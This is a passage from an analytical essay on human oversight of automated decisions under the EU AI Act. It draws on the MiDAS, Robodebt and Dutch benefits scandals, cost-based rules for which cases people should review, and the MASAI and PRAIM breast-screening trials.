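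Laux and Ruschemeier reject the reading that a warning in the manual is enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a warning that changes nothing does not meet that requirement. The experiments support them, since the participants were aware of the risk in the ordinary sense of the word, but this did not help enough. The bankers and recruiters had read that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as often as the fair one. The programmers knew that the automatic check was incomplete, and the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training.

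Proving a breach would also be difficult. One wrongly confirmed refusal doesn't establish automation bias, because the officer may have had her own reasons for it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions, including the time stamps of decisions. A log showing that an officer spent 1.2 seconds on each file would be strong evidence of automation bias.

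The duty could also make officers distrust the system too much. A provider that fears liability might warn them to doubt every score, and they would then overturn more of the good ones. With a system that is wrong ten times in a thousand, as in the last row of the table above, that would do more harm than good. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people and AI interact, including research on other biases. They see experimental tests of every oversight arrangement as a possible gold standard, but doubt that the EU is keen to require something so expensive.

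Article 14's awareness duty also does not apply to systems that escape the high-risk category because they only support a human assessment. Automation bias can lead the person making that assessment to defer to the system, so that its output becomes the actual decision.

### Four conditions from the EDPS

The EDPS takes its conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Its own paper is not a legal interpretation, but it is the most practical guidance so far from an EU authority. It also supplies cases in which one of the conditions failed:

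| Condition | At the bank | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer has the means to intervene | The officer can change a refusal before it goes out | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the nose down |
| She has the information to judge the output | She sees the payslips and knows where the scorer is weak | Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge IBM's cancer treatment software |
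| She is free to use her judgement | No manager penalises her for overrides | Some Polish job centres discouraged or forbade advisers from changing an algorithm's classification of job seekers |
| Her intentions fit the role | She wants to prevent wrong decisions, not just clear the queue | Robodebt staff worked to targets for the number of notices |

Most of the EDPS's practical advice serves one of these conditions. Organisations should allow enough time for review and use training to show overseers examples of the system failing. Where speed matters less, an officer can record her own view before seeing the score, so that the score cannot anchor her. External auditors should check how often overseers accept the system's output. In Spain, police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. As with the bank's override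 rate, we can't tell from that number alone whether the software was good or the officers were inattentive, so an auditor would have to look at the cases where the software was wrong.

Faas and colleagues describe the third condition slightly differently, as self-control, meaning that the overseer is in charge of her own actions and not, for example, exhausted or drunk. A bank can formally satisfy the EDPS's version and still have officers who are too tired late in the day to use their freedom.

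The four conditions are necessary, but I doubt that an inspector who finds them in place can conclude that oversight works. Participants in the programming study missed 61% of the hidden defects, even though they could see all of the code, edit it and reject it, and nothing suggests that they wanted to hand in bad work.

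## What oversight protects besides accuracy

If the bank tests its officers and finds that they introduce as many errors as they correct, it could stop using them to review decisions without lowering its accuracy. But an accuracy rate counts every wrong refusal the same, whether the mistakes fall on different people or always on the same group. It also doesn't show whether the people refused could do anything about the decision.

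### Why repeated errors do more harm

At the online lender with 5,000 applications a day, officers working alone would wrongly refuse 2% of applicants, or 100 people, for all sorts of reasons. The scorer wrongly refuses only 50, but all of them are seasonal workers, because it spreads their summer wages over the whole year.

If one officer wrongly refuses an applicant, she can apply again and will probably get a different officer and a better answer. But the software applies the same rule to a seasonal worker each time she applies, including at any other lenders that have bought it. After 250 working days, the lender has wrongly refused 12,500 applications from seasonal workers.

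Officials can also share mistakes, if they work from the same bad manual or have the same prejudice. Software has the advantage that an engineer can correct a rule for everyone at once. The harm from a faulty rule is roughly the number of people it affects each day multiplied by the number of days until somebody stops it. Automation can greatly increase the number of people affected each day, so stopping a faulty rule quickly matters more.

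### MiDAS: silence counted as fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to detect and punish benefit fraud. A 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. MiDAS classified claimants as having committed intentional fraud by default if they failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post. It did the same if they ticked certain boxes, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information.

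MiDAS then issued the notices and billed claimants for the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. If they did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and wages. The agency charged Patti Jo Cahoo $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties because she had not answered a questionnaire on her online account. She was no longer claiming benefits and had stopped reading the agency's messages.

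The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, and reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from roughly the first 20,000 of these cases (Associated Press, 2017). In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS may therefore have been fairly good at finding overpayments, but the state also used it to decide intent, which it had no means of establishing.

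The computer had referred the other 22,589 cases to an investigator, and the agency still reversed 44% of them. That is a better result, though the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. Staff who decided cases used the same "logic trees" as the computer, so they would often have reached the same wrong answer.

One bad rule caused most of the wrong fraud findings in the cases with staff involvement. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the reversals at the halfway stage were cases in which the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in January, loses her job and claims benefits from February. If her wages are averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, she seems to earn about $460 a week while claiming to be out of work.

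CSG, a consultancy, had advised the agency to have an examiner review the decisions MiDAS recommended, but the agency let the system decide many cases by itself. An examiner who had to find evidence of intent would probably have stopped many of the false findings, but one who only checked whether the claimant had replied would have confirmed them.

A small sample would have been enough to expose the problem. If staff had properly investigated 100 of the computer's findings in the first month, they would have expected to overturn about 85. According to a later ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's director switched off the automatic decisions in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. By then MiDAS had been running for 22 months. Each month of earlier warning would have prevented about 1,550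 false findings on average.

The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency refunded $20.8 million and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Another $20 million went to about 3,000 claimants under a settlement (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the shutdown.

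### Robodebt: an unlawful average

Robodebt used a similar average on a national scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the fortnightly income those people had reported, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). People who could not explain the difference owed a debt.

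For example, a student works for half the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, then stops and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives A$500 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500. An expert who advised the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

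The Law Society Journal reports that by late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Over the life of the Robodebt scheme, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The first settlement, in 2021, added A$112 million in compensation, and the one the court approved in June 2026 adds as much as A$548.5 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

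In the Robodebt case, it would have helped to have officials who could demand real fortnightly figures and refuse to raise a debt without them. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summarised the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That summary is only partly convincing, because an official who calculates the same average gets the same wrong debt. Robodebt had a manual phase in 2015 and later versions with more staff, according to BTW Media, and employees processed notices to meet targets.

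Many people noticed the error. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and a tribunal rejected the method in numerous decisions. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government gave up the method. Better review of individual files would have protected some people, but ending the scheme required someone with both the power to stop it and the will to use that power.

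MiDAS and Robodebt followed rules that people had written and did not use machine learning. The preamble to the AI Act excludes systems that merely carry out such rules, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to either, even in Europe. The two cases are good evidence of what happens when nobody stops a faulty automated process, but weaker evidence for this law.

### The Dutch benefits scandal: machine learning and a harsh rule

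From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a machine-learning model, which learned from earlier cases, to assign risk scores to applications for childcare benefit. The Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million for discriminatory and unlawful use of nationality data.

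The model scored applications but made no finding of fraud, and an official checked those with the highest scores. But according to Amnesty International's 2021 report on the scandal, the official received no information about why a score was high. Without that information, a reviewer can hardly tell whether a high score came from something suspicious in the application or from the applicant's foreign nationality.

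People also caused most of what happened next. Officials and courts read the law as requiring parents to repay the entire benefit even if they had paid slightly too little of their own share. A parent who had received €9,000 and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her share might owe all €9,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until October 2019. In August 2017, the national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month.

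The Dutch government offered victims of the childcare benefits scandal at least €30,000 each. Early estimates counted roughly 26,000 affected parents, which would bring the total to at least €780 million, and the number of recognised victims has since grown well beyond 26,000. It is hard to give an error rate like Michigan's, because many parents had made some mistake in their paperwork and the injustice lay in the size of the penalty.

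Effective oversight of the model could have stopped part of this. Someone who compared scores by nationality would have seen the pattern, and an official who knew the reasons for a score could have questioned them. Oversight of the model would not have changed the repayment rule, which officials applied deliberately and judges approved.

### A claim to be heard

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) identify three links between human oversight and fairness. Overseers can correct errors and bias, they give the law a person to hold responsible, and they can bring empathy to a decision. In their example of empathy, a teacher asks a failing student what is wrong, learns of a learning disability or trouble at home, and can then offer more time or a different kind of test. *Better together?* argues that the AI Act only partly provides for these aims.

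People want more than empathy from being heard. Taking someone's property without listening to him first can be a wrong in itself, even if he gets it back. Michigan's unemployment agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, a former benefit claimant. He protested in time, but six months later, with his protest still unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. It eventually accepted that he had been entitled to the benefits and had misled nobody, and gave the money back. Four of the seven judges of the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that claimants like him could still sue for damages.

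One can object that people want the right decision far more than they want to be heard. An applicant who is entitled to a benefit is better off receiving it from software than being refused it by a sympathetic official. Listening to applicants also favours those who speak well, and the official's sympathy may depend on who the applicant is.

That objection is strong when the person has nothing relevant to add, but it fails when the decision depends on something only they can supply, such as what they meant when they filled in a form. In Michigan, 15% of the reversals at the halfway stage came after the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. The claim also seems stronger against a state that accuses people of fraud than against a bank that refuses a loan, because the bank takes nothing the applicant already has.

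### A fast answer with a good appeal

A hearing can come after the decision. Perhaps people would be better off with an instant automated decision and a proper appeal than with a careful official who takes weeks, because delay also harms applicants, especially those who need the money for rent.

Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit. If officials decide, each applicant waits 20 days, and the officials wrongly refuse 30 of them. If software decides, it answers at once and wrongly refuses 50, but anyone who objects gets a correct decision from an official within 14 days. The software is clearly better. Even if all 50 object, they wait a combined 700 days at most. When officials decide, the 1,000 applicants wait a combined 20,000 days, and 30 of them still have to appeal.

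If only one in ten objects, the software leaves 45 entitled people without the benefit and the officials leave 27. Even if the additional 18 go without it for a year, they lose 6,570 days in total, far fewer than the 19,000 or so that everyone else saves. But a year without the money is probably much worse for one person than 20 days without it is for each of 18 people, so comparing total days is not enough to choose between the software and the officials.

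The number of people who object therefore matters a great deal, and under MiDAS few did. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, and nobody appealed in the other 62,784. The agency later reversed 70% of the cases without an appeal. Many claimants had not learned of the accusation before the 30-day deadline passed, because the notices went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer used.

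Robodebt had a different defect. UTS (2023), an Australian university, notes that the letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so people could not work out whether it was wrong. An appeal protects people only if they know about the decision, understand the reason and have time to respond. (In the EU those rights come mainly from the GDPR, not from Article 14.)

The appeal must also reach someone who can change the result. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) reports that assessors in Australian aged care now enter a person's details into a program that calculates the support package, and cannot override the result, however kindly they listen. An override power like the one in Article 14 would let them change it.

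The objection mostly holds for simple grants, and Scotland already lets a computer approve some benefit claims without an official. Even the Robodebt commission accepted that automation can make government services faster and more accessible "when done well" (quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*).

Paying quickly has its own cost, though. During the pandemic, lawmakers from both parties urged the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to rush money to people, according to its *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). Bridge Michigan reported that the agency paid out $39 billion, of which state auditors found at least $3.9 billion was improper. A government might reasonably have accepted that in an emergency, since the alternative was to leave people without an income.

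When the authority wants money from the applicant, speed helps only the authority. The decision can still be automatic if collection waits until an official has dealt with any objection. Under that rule, Michigan would not have taken Bauserman's tax refund, and it could have held off without delaying anyone's benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) similarly recommended that the agency generally not begin or continue recovery while someone disputes the debt.

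### Someone who answers for the decision

Corrêa and her co-authors point out that an AI system has no legal personality, so no court can hold it liable. Human oversight provides a person to whom the law can apply.

But the law can already hold the organisation that uses the system responsible. Michigan and Australia paid because states are legal persons, and so are banks. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, writes that an organisation remains accountable for its decisions under the GDPR and must also answer for its human reviewers. Levitina wants organisations to assess their reviewers' competence and character as carefully as they assess the software.

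Green's worry that oversight lets organisations avoid responsibility applies here too. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare vague talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They note that the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. Under that exclusion, a company could have gained from claiming a human role without saying what the person did.

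An overseer therefore adds little where compensation is concerned. The applicant has more use for another kind of answerability, in which someone at the bank knows how her case went and can explain and correct it. A large organisation can pay damages years later even if nobody there was ever able to explain or correct her case.

### When the overseer takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person nearest to an automated system a "moral crumple zone". In her account, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes this blame despite having had little control over what happened. The legal scholar Melanie Fink calls an overseer in this position a "liability sponge".

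Suppose an officer at the bank has seven hours to sign 400 refusals, or about a minute for each, and a newspaper then discovers that the scorer has been rejecting seasonal workers. The danger is that she could be blamed because she signed all the letters, rather than the manager who set the quota.

The MiDAS lawsuits show part of this pattern. The claimants sued the head of the unit that collected overpayments and a manager in the bankruptcy unit, among others. The head of the collection unit had no role in deciding who had committed fraud and no power to stop collection. The bankruptcy manager had no training in assessing fraud and did not know about the automatic decisions. The judge dismissed the claims against both.

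So the courts did not hold staff without authority liable, and in the end they did not hold their superiors liable either. Two higher-ranking supervisors, one of them the director who had approved the forms, lost in the district court. They won on appeal in June 2023, when the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. The state paid its settlement, and the people who ran MiDAS owed nothing in this case. Elish's worry is therefore plausible for overseers, but an organisation can also fail in the opposite way, when no one is held personally responsible.

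The remedy for both is to give people responsibility only for what they have the authority and time to do. If the bank expects the officer to stop bad refusals, she must be able to stop them without asking permission. CSG's proposal for MiDAS got this wrong by requiring examiners to get a manager's approval to disagree with the system, but not to agree with it. That makes agreeing easier, so an examiner with a long queue will tend to agree.

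Likewise, whoever gives one officer seven hours for 40 hours of reviews should answer for the errors she misses because she lacked time. The bank can record who set the quota as easily as it records who signed the letter.

Warnings about the rule itself need to reach someone who can change it. One of the two supervisors, a lawyer, testified that he had advised against MiDAS's rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". If the bank's officer reports that seasonal workers keep failing under the rule, a named manager should have to suspend it or give written reasons for keeping it. Responsibility for later refusals under that rule then passes to the manager.

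Overseers should still bear some responsibility, because someone who can never be at fault has less reason to check. If the officer had six minutes, and the payslip showed €3,000 while the screen showed €300, the bank can fairly ask her why she signed.

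## How to decide which cases a person should review

An officer can spend six minutes on a file only if she gets a limited number of files, so the bank has to choose which cases to send her.

### When a review is worth its cost

The calculation needs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the system's output is wrong
- *h*, the chance that the officer corrects a wrong output
- *f*, the chance that she spoils a right one
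- *L*, the loss from a wrong decision
- *c*, the cost of the review, including the delay

In any one case, the officer removes an error with probability *p* × *h* and adds one with probability (1 − *p*) × *f*. Review pays when

*L* × [*p* × *h* − (1 − *p*) × *f*] > *c*

Suppose she corrects 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of right ones, and a wrong decision costs €5,000. A review costs €12, of which €4 pays for six minutes of her time and €8 is business the bank loses because some applicants don't wait. (All these figures are invented.)

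| Chance that the output is wrong | Errors corrected per 100 files | Errors added per 100 files | Value of a review before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.96 | −€38 |
| 5% | 3 | 1.9 | €55 |
| 30% | 18 | 1.4 | €830 |

At 2%, review does harm even if it is free. Setting the two sides of the formula equal gives the break-even point:

*p* = (*f* + *c*/*L*) / (*h* + *f*) = 0.0224 / 0.62, or about 3.6%

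For an €8,000 loan, the break-even point would still be 3.2% if the review cost nothing, so the expense and delay that critics complain about hardly affect which cases are worth reviewing. The officer's own mistakes matter far more. If she changed 1% of correct decisions to wrong ones instead of 2%, the break-even point would fall to 2%. For small sums, the expense and delay matter more than her mistakes. With only €60 at stake, a €12 review is worthwhile only when the system is more than 35% likely to be wrong.

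The online lender with 5,000 applications a day shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of being wrong on each of 400 applications and a 1% chance on each of the other 4,600.

| Policy | Files reviewed a day | Wrong decisions left | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 126 | €0 |
| Review of the 400 doubtful cases | 400 | 84 | €4,800 |
| Review of everything | 5,000 | 148 | €60,000 |

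Full review costs the most and leaves the most errors. With no review, 42 more people a day would get a wrong decision than under selective review. A lender that looked only at the average error rate, 2.5%, would still drop review altogether, because that rate is below break-even.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assigns the same cost to every mistake. Suppose a refusal has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the officer reverses a sound refusal, the bank may lose €5,000 on a bad loan. If she lets a wrong refusal stand, the bank loses perhaps €600 in profit. Counting only the bank's money, the review is worth €18 − €95, a loss of €77. But a wrong refusal also harms the applicant, who may have to borrow elsewhere on worse terms or go without. If that harm comes to €4,400, a wrong refusal costs €5,000 in total and the review is worth €55 again. A bank that counts only its own money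 will therefore review too few refusals, which is a reason to regulate these reviews.

The formula can't account for rights, so it is useful only where the law leaves the bank a choice. An applicant who is entitled to human intervention under the GDPR gets it even if the system is 99.9% likely to be right.

The formula also treats each error as separate. If the scorer wrongly refuses 50 seasonal workers a day, correcting one refusal is worth €5,000. But if the officer also recognises the pattern and an engineer repairs the rule, the same six minutes of review save €250,000 a day. A file that is probably fine can therefore still be worth reviewing for what it reveals about other files.

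Finally, *h* and *f* can change. An overloaded officer makes fewer corrections, and one who rarely meets an error may stop looking. The bank can measure *h* and *f* by planting test cases, but it should do this separately for each kind of case it sends her, because an officer may be good at spotting a misread payslip but no better than the system at predicting whether a new restaurant will survive.

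### Systems that pass on doubtful cases

To send officers only the doubtful cases, the bank needs a way to identify them. The oldest method uses the system's confidence. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Under Chow's rule, the system answers only if the probability of its most likely answer is above a threshold. Otherwise it "rejects" the case, which means it gives no answer, not that it refuses the loan.

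The threshold for referring a case to a person depends on how bad a referral is compared with an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a referral is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer. The system then answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and refers everything in between. At 70%, a yes would be wrong three times in ten, an expected loss of 0.3 errors, compared with 0.2 for a referral. The system does not need a precise probability, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

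The bank would set this threshold far too low if it counted the €12 cost of a referral but ignored its officers' mistakes. For a perfect officer, *h* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the break-even formula reduces to *p* > *c*/*L*. That gives a threshold of 0.24%, one-fifteenth of the 3.6% for a realistic officer. At the lower threshold, the bank would refer thousands of files for which review does more harm than good on average.

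A system's prediction can be uncertain for different reasons, and human review helps more with some than with others. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A case is ambiguous if similar past cases had different outcomes, or if the model is too simple to tell the outcomes apart. A case is novel if it resembles nothing in the training data, for example an application from someone whose employer is abroad and pays in another currency.

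More data of the same kind often won't resolve an ambiguous case, and neither will an officer who reads the same data. If half of all applicants with a certain record default, she can only guess whether a particular one will, unless she can find out more, for instance by telephone. She is more useful in a novel case, such as an application with a foreign payslip, because she can work out what the payslip means without having seen many others like it.

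The two kinds of doubt also require different software. A separate filter can catch novel applications before they reach the scorer, and the bank can add one to any model it has bought. Because the filter works independently of the scorer, it can't account for where the scorer tends to go wrong. A check that runs after scoring can use the scorer's confidence to find ambiguous cases, but Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the check is only as good as the confidence measure. Developers can also train a single model to both make predictions and refer cases. This may work better, but it requires detailed knowledge of the model, which a bank that buys its software is unlikely to have.

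A confidence threshold does not account for who will review the case. In learning to defer, a system either decides a case or delegates it to a human expert, aiming to delegate where the person is likely to do better, not simply wherever the system is unsure. Such a system might keep the restaurant loan, which is hard for both the system and the person, and hand over the payslip. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) credits this line of research to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and to Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

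A system that decides which cases to refer to a person can also choose which person reviews each one. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes an experiment with grainy pictures of ten kinds of object and three simulated experts, built from real people's answers, who each knew four of the ten kinds. The method learned to send each picture to a suitable expert, so the experts it chose were right much more often than those chosen by the comparison methods. A bank could likewise send applications from self-employed people to an officer who understands business accounts. But the experts in the experiment were always available and had clearly defined strengths, which is rarely true of loan officers.

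Officers also have limited time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats the cost of a referral as changing with the queue. If a backlog raises the cost of a review from €12 to €100 because more applicants give up, the break-even point rises from 3.6% to 6.5%, and the system should stop referring some cases it would have referred when the queue was shorter. This makes sense for the lender, but an applicant might reasonably ask why her chance of human review depends on how busy the office is.

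### Reviewing every refusal

A simpler rule is to let the system approve applications and have a person review every refusal, much as Canada does with visas and Scotland with its child payment. This rule needs no confidence measure, is easy to explain, and protects the people with most to lose. Because the reviewer can only overturn refusals, no applicant ends up worse off than under the system alone, unless she is given a loan she can't repay.

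The rule is expensive for the online lender. If the system refuses 30% of applicants, officers have to review 1,500 files a day, which takes about 25 officers, compared with seven for the 400 doubtful cases. Many of the refusals will be obviously right, and each review gives an officer another chance to approve a bad loan. Whether the rule is worth it depends mostly on how much worse a wrong refusal is than a wrong approval. The case for it is much stronger for benefits that people need for rent than for a second credit card, where it is weak.

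The rule also leaves all approvals unexamined. If a forged payslip gets an application approved, no officer opens the file. The bank could combine the two methods by reviewing refusals above a certain amount and any case, approved or refused, in which the scorer's confidence is low.

### Confident mistakes and random audits

Every method that relies on the system's confidence misses the errors the system makes with high confidence. The scorer that spreads a seasonal worker's summer wages over the year calculates a low income, gives her a low score and refuses her with high confidence. Her case therefore never reaches an officer, and neither do the cases of the 49 others that day.

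A threshold that suits the data when the developer sets it can also become wrong later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored scans from the British health service. The researchers then ran the system alongside normal screening at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and the new scans differed enough from the stored ones that they had to recalibrate the threshold. A recession might similarly force a bank to recalibrate its threshold.

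Learning from the officers' corrections does not solve this problem. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out that, in its setting, the system gets feedback only on the cases it refers to a person. If the system never refers seasonal workers' cases, officers never correct its mistakes on them.

The remedy is to randomly select some of the cases that the system decided alone and have someone investigate them properly. The rarer the errors, the more cases this takes. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions are all correct is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 cases that is 37%, so an audit of that size would find no errors more than a third of the time. For 300 cases it is 4.9%, which leaves a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

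| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed for a 95% chance of meeting an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number is three divided by the error rate. It does not depend on how many decisions the system makes, so a lender with 5,000 applications a day needs no larger sample than one with 500, and the large lender's audit costs less per decision. Conversely, if 300 random cases turn up no error, the bank can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. (At 5,000 applications a day, that could still mean almost 50 wrong decisions.)

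The figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. If she catches only 60% of them, she needs about 500 cases. She will miss every wrongly refused seasonal worker if she just repeats the scorer's calculation, so she has to ask for payslips or ring the applicant. If that takes half an hour per case, thirty audits a day would cost the lender €600 a day and cover 300 cases in two working weeks. The audit would find about three wrong refusals, and the auditor would easily notice that all three applicants worked only in summer.

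Small groups need their own samples. If the lender has 20 applicants a day from one profession and gets half of them wrong, those errors make up 0.2% of all decisions. A general audit would need about 1,500 cases for a 95% chance of finding one of these errors, while five cases drawn from that profession would give a 97% chance. Someone has to suspect the group first, and monitoring aggregate refusal rates can give them a reason to.

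### The best real test: breast screening in Sweden

Selective review has been tested most thoroughly so far in breast screening. European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, although *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that more than 99% of screening scans show no cancer. Radiologists are scarce and spend most of their reading time on healthy women.

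The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the second group, the AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

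The AI could also mark suspicious spots on scans with a risk score of 8 or more. Radiologists were supposed to turn on these marks only after reading the scan themselves, but they could see the risk score from the start. The researchers wanted the score to make them look harder at high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms on the rest.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
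| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled for further tests | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found later, before the next screening was due or within two years | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with about as many false alarms. They also used their own judgment. They recalled only 39% of the women whose scans the software flagged as the riskiest 1% or so, although these women were meant to be recalled unless the finding was obviously false.

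Screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement. The more important test is the rate of interval cancers in the bottom row of the table, which are cancers that screening missed or that grew afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

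*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press release carried by ecancer, presents this as a 12% reduction. However, the confidence interval includes no difference, and an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the reduction nonsignificant. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the method if it was at most 20% worse, and the interval's upper limit was 18%. The trial therefore gives good evidence that dropping the second reading for most scans did not let many more cancers through, but only weak evidence that the new method let fewer through.

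Screening caught 80.5% of the known cancers with AI and 73.8% without, but this comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage a little. The women were randomly assigned, so about as many should have had cancer in each group, yet the AI group had 420 known cancers by the end and the other had 355. The extra cancers must mostly be ones that ordinary screening would have found in a later round, or never. Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in the mildest early-stage type, which suggests that most of the extra cancers were worth finding.

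At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the study does not show what happens without a human reader. In the press release, Gommers says that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI. The study also can't separate the effects of the triage and the marks on the images. The triage reduced the radiologists' work, but the marks may have helped them find many of the extra cancers. A bank that copied only the triage could not count on both benefits.

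### Germany's experience with scans tagged "normal"

The German PRAIM study comes closer to leaving people out, though two radiologists still read each scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged 57% of scans as normal and left most of the others unmarked. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% harmless, a "safety net" alert prompted a second look. Radiologists accepted about half of these alerts, which led to cancer diagnoses for 204 women.

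An earlier test on stored scans suggested that this division of labour would work. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the software alone caught 84.6% of cancers and the average radiologist 87.2%, but the two together caught 89.8%, with fewer false alarms than either. In PRAIM, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI, at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to get quickly through the scans tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and their result held up under several other methods. But much of the difference they report comes from the correction, since the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 before it.

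The study is especially useful because it counted the software's confident mistakes. Among the 262,055 scans that the software had tagged normal, radiologists found 45 cancers, or about one in 5,800. A random audit would need to include more than 17,000 of these scans to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cancer. The true number of cancers is probably higher, because radiologists typically spent only 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal and nobody had yet counted the cancers that both they and the software missed.

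It is not obvious that radiologists should read scans the software has tagged normal. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women with such scans, and 20 of them had cancer. At the average of 39 seconds a scan, one reader would spend about 84 hours for each cancer found, and 94 healthy women would go through a frightening recall. Many people would accept that to catch a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read these scans. Radiologists would have had 57% less to read and would have recalled 15% fewer women than under ordinary double reading, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. However, no programme in the study actually left scans unread.

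A British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, modelled several arrangements and also found that triage could reduce the workload, by 44% with one missed cancer or by 37% with none. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, concluded that triage consistently halves the workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second reader with AI in every case may save much less work, because someone must arbitrate when the radiologist and the software disagree.

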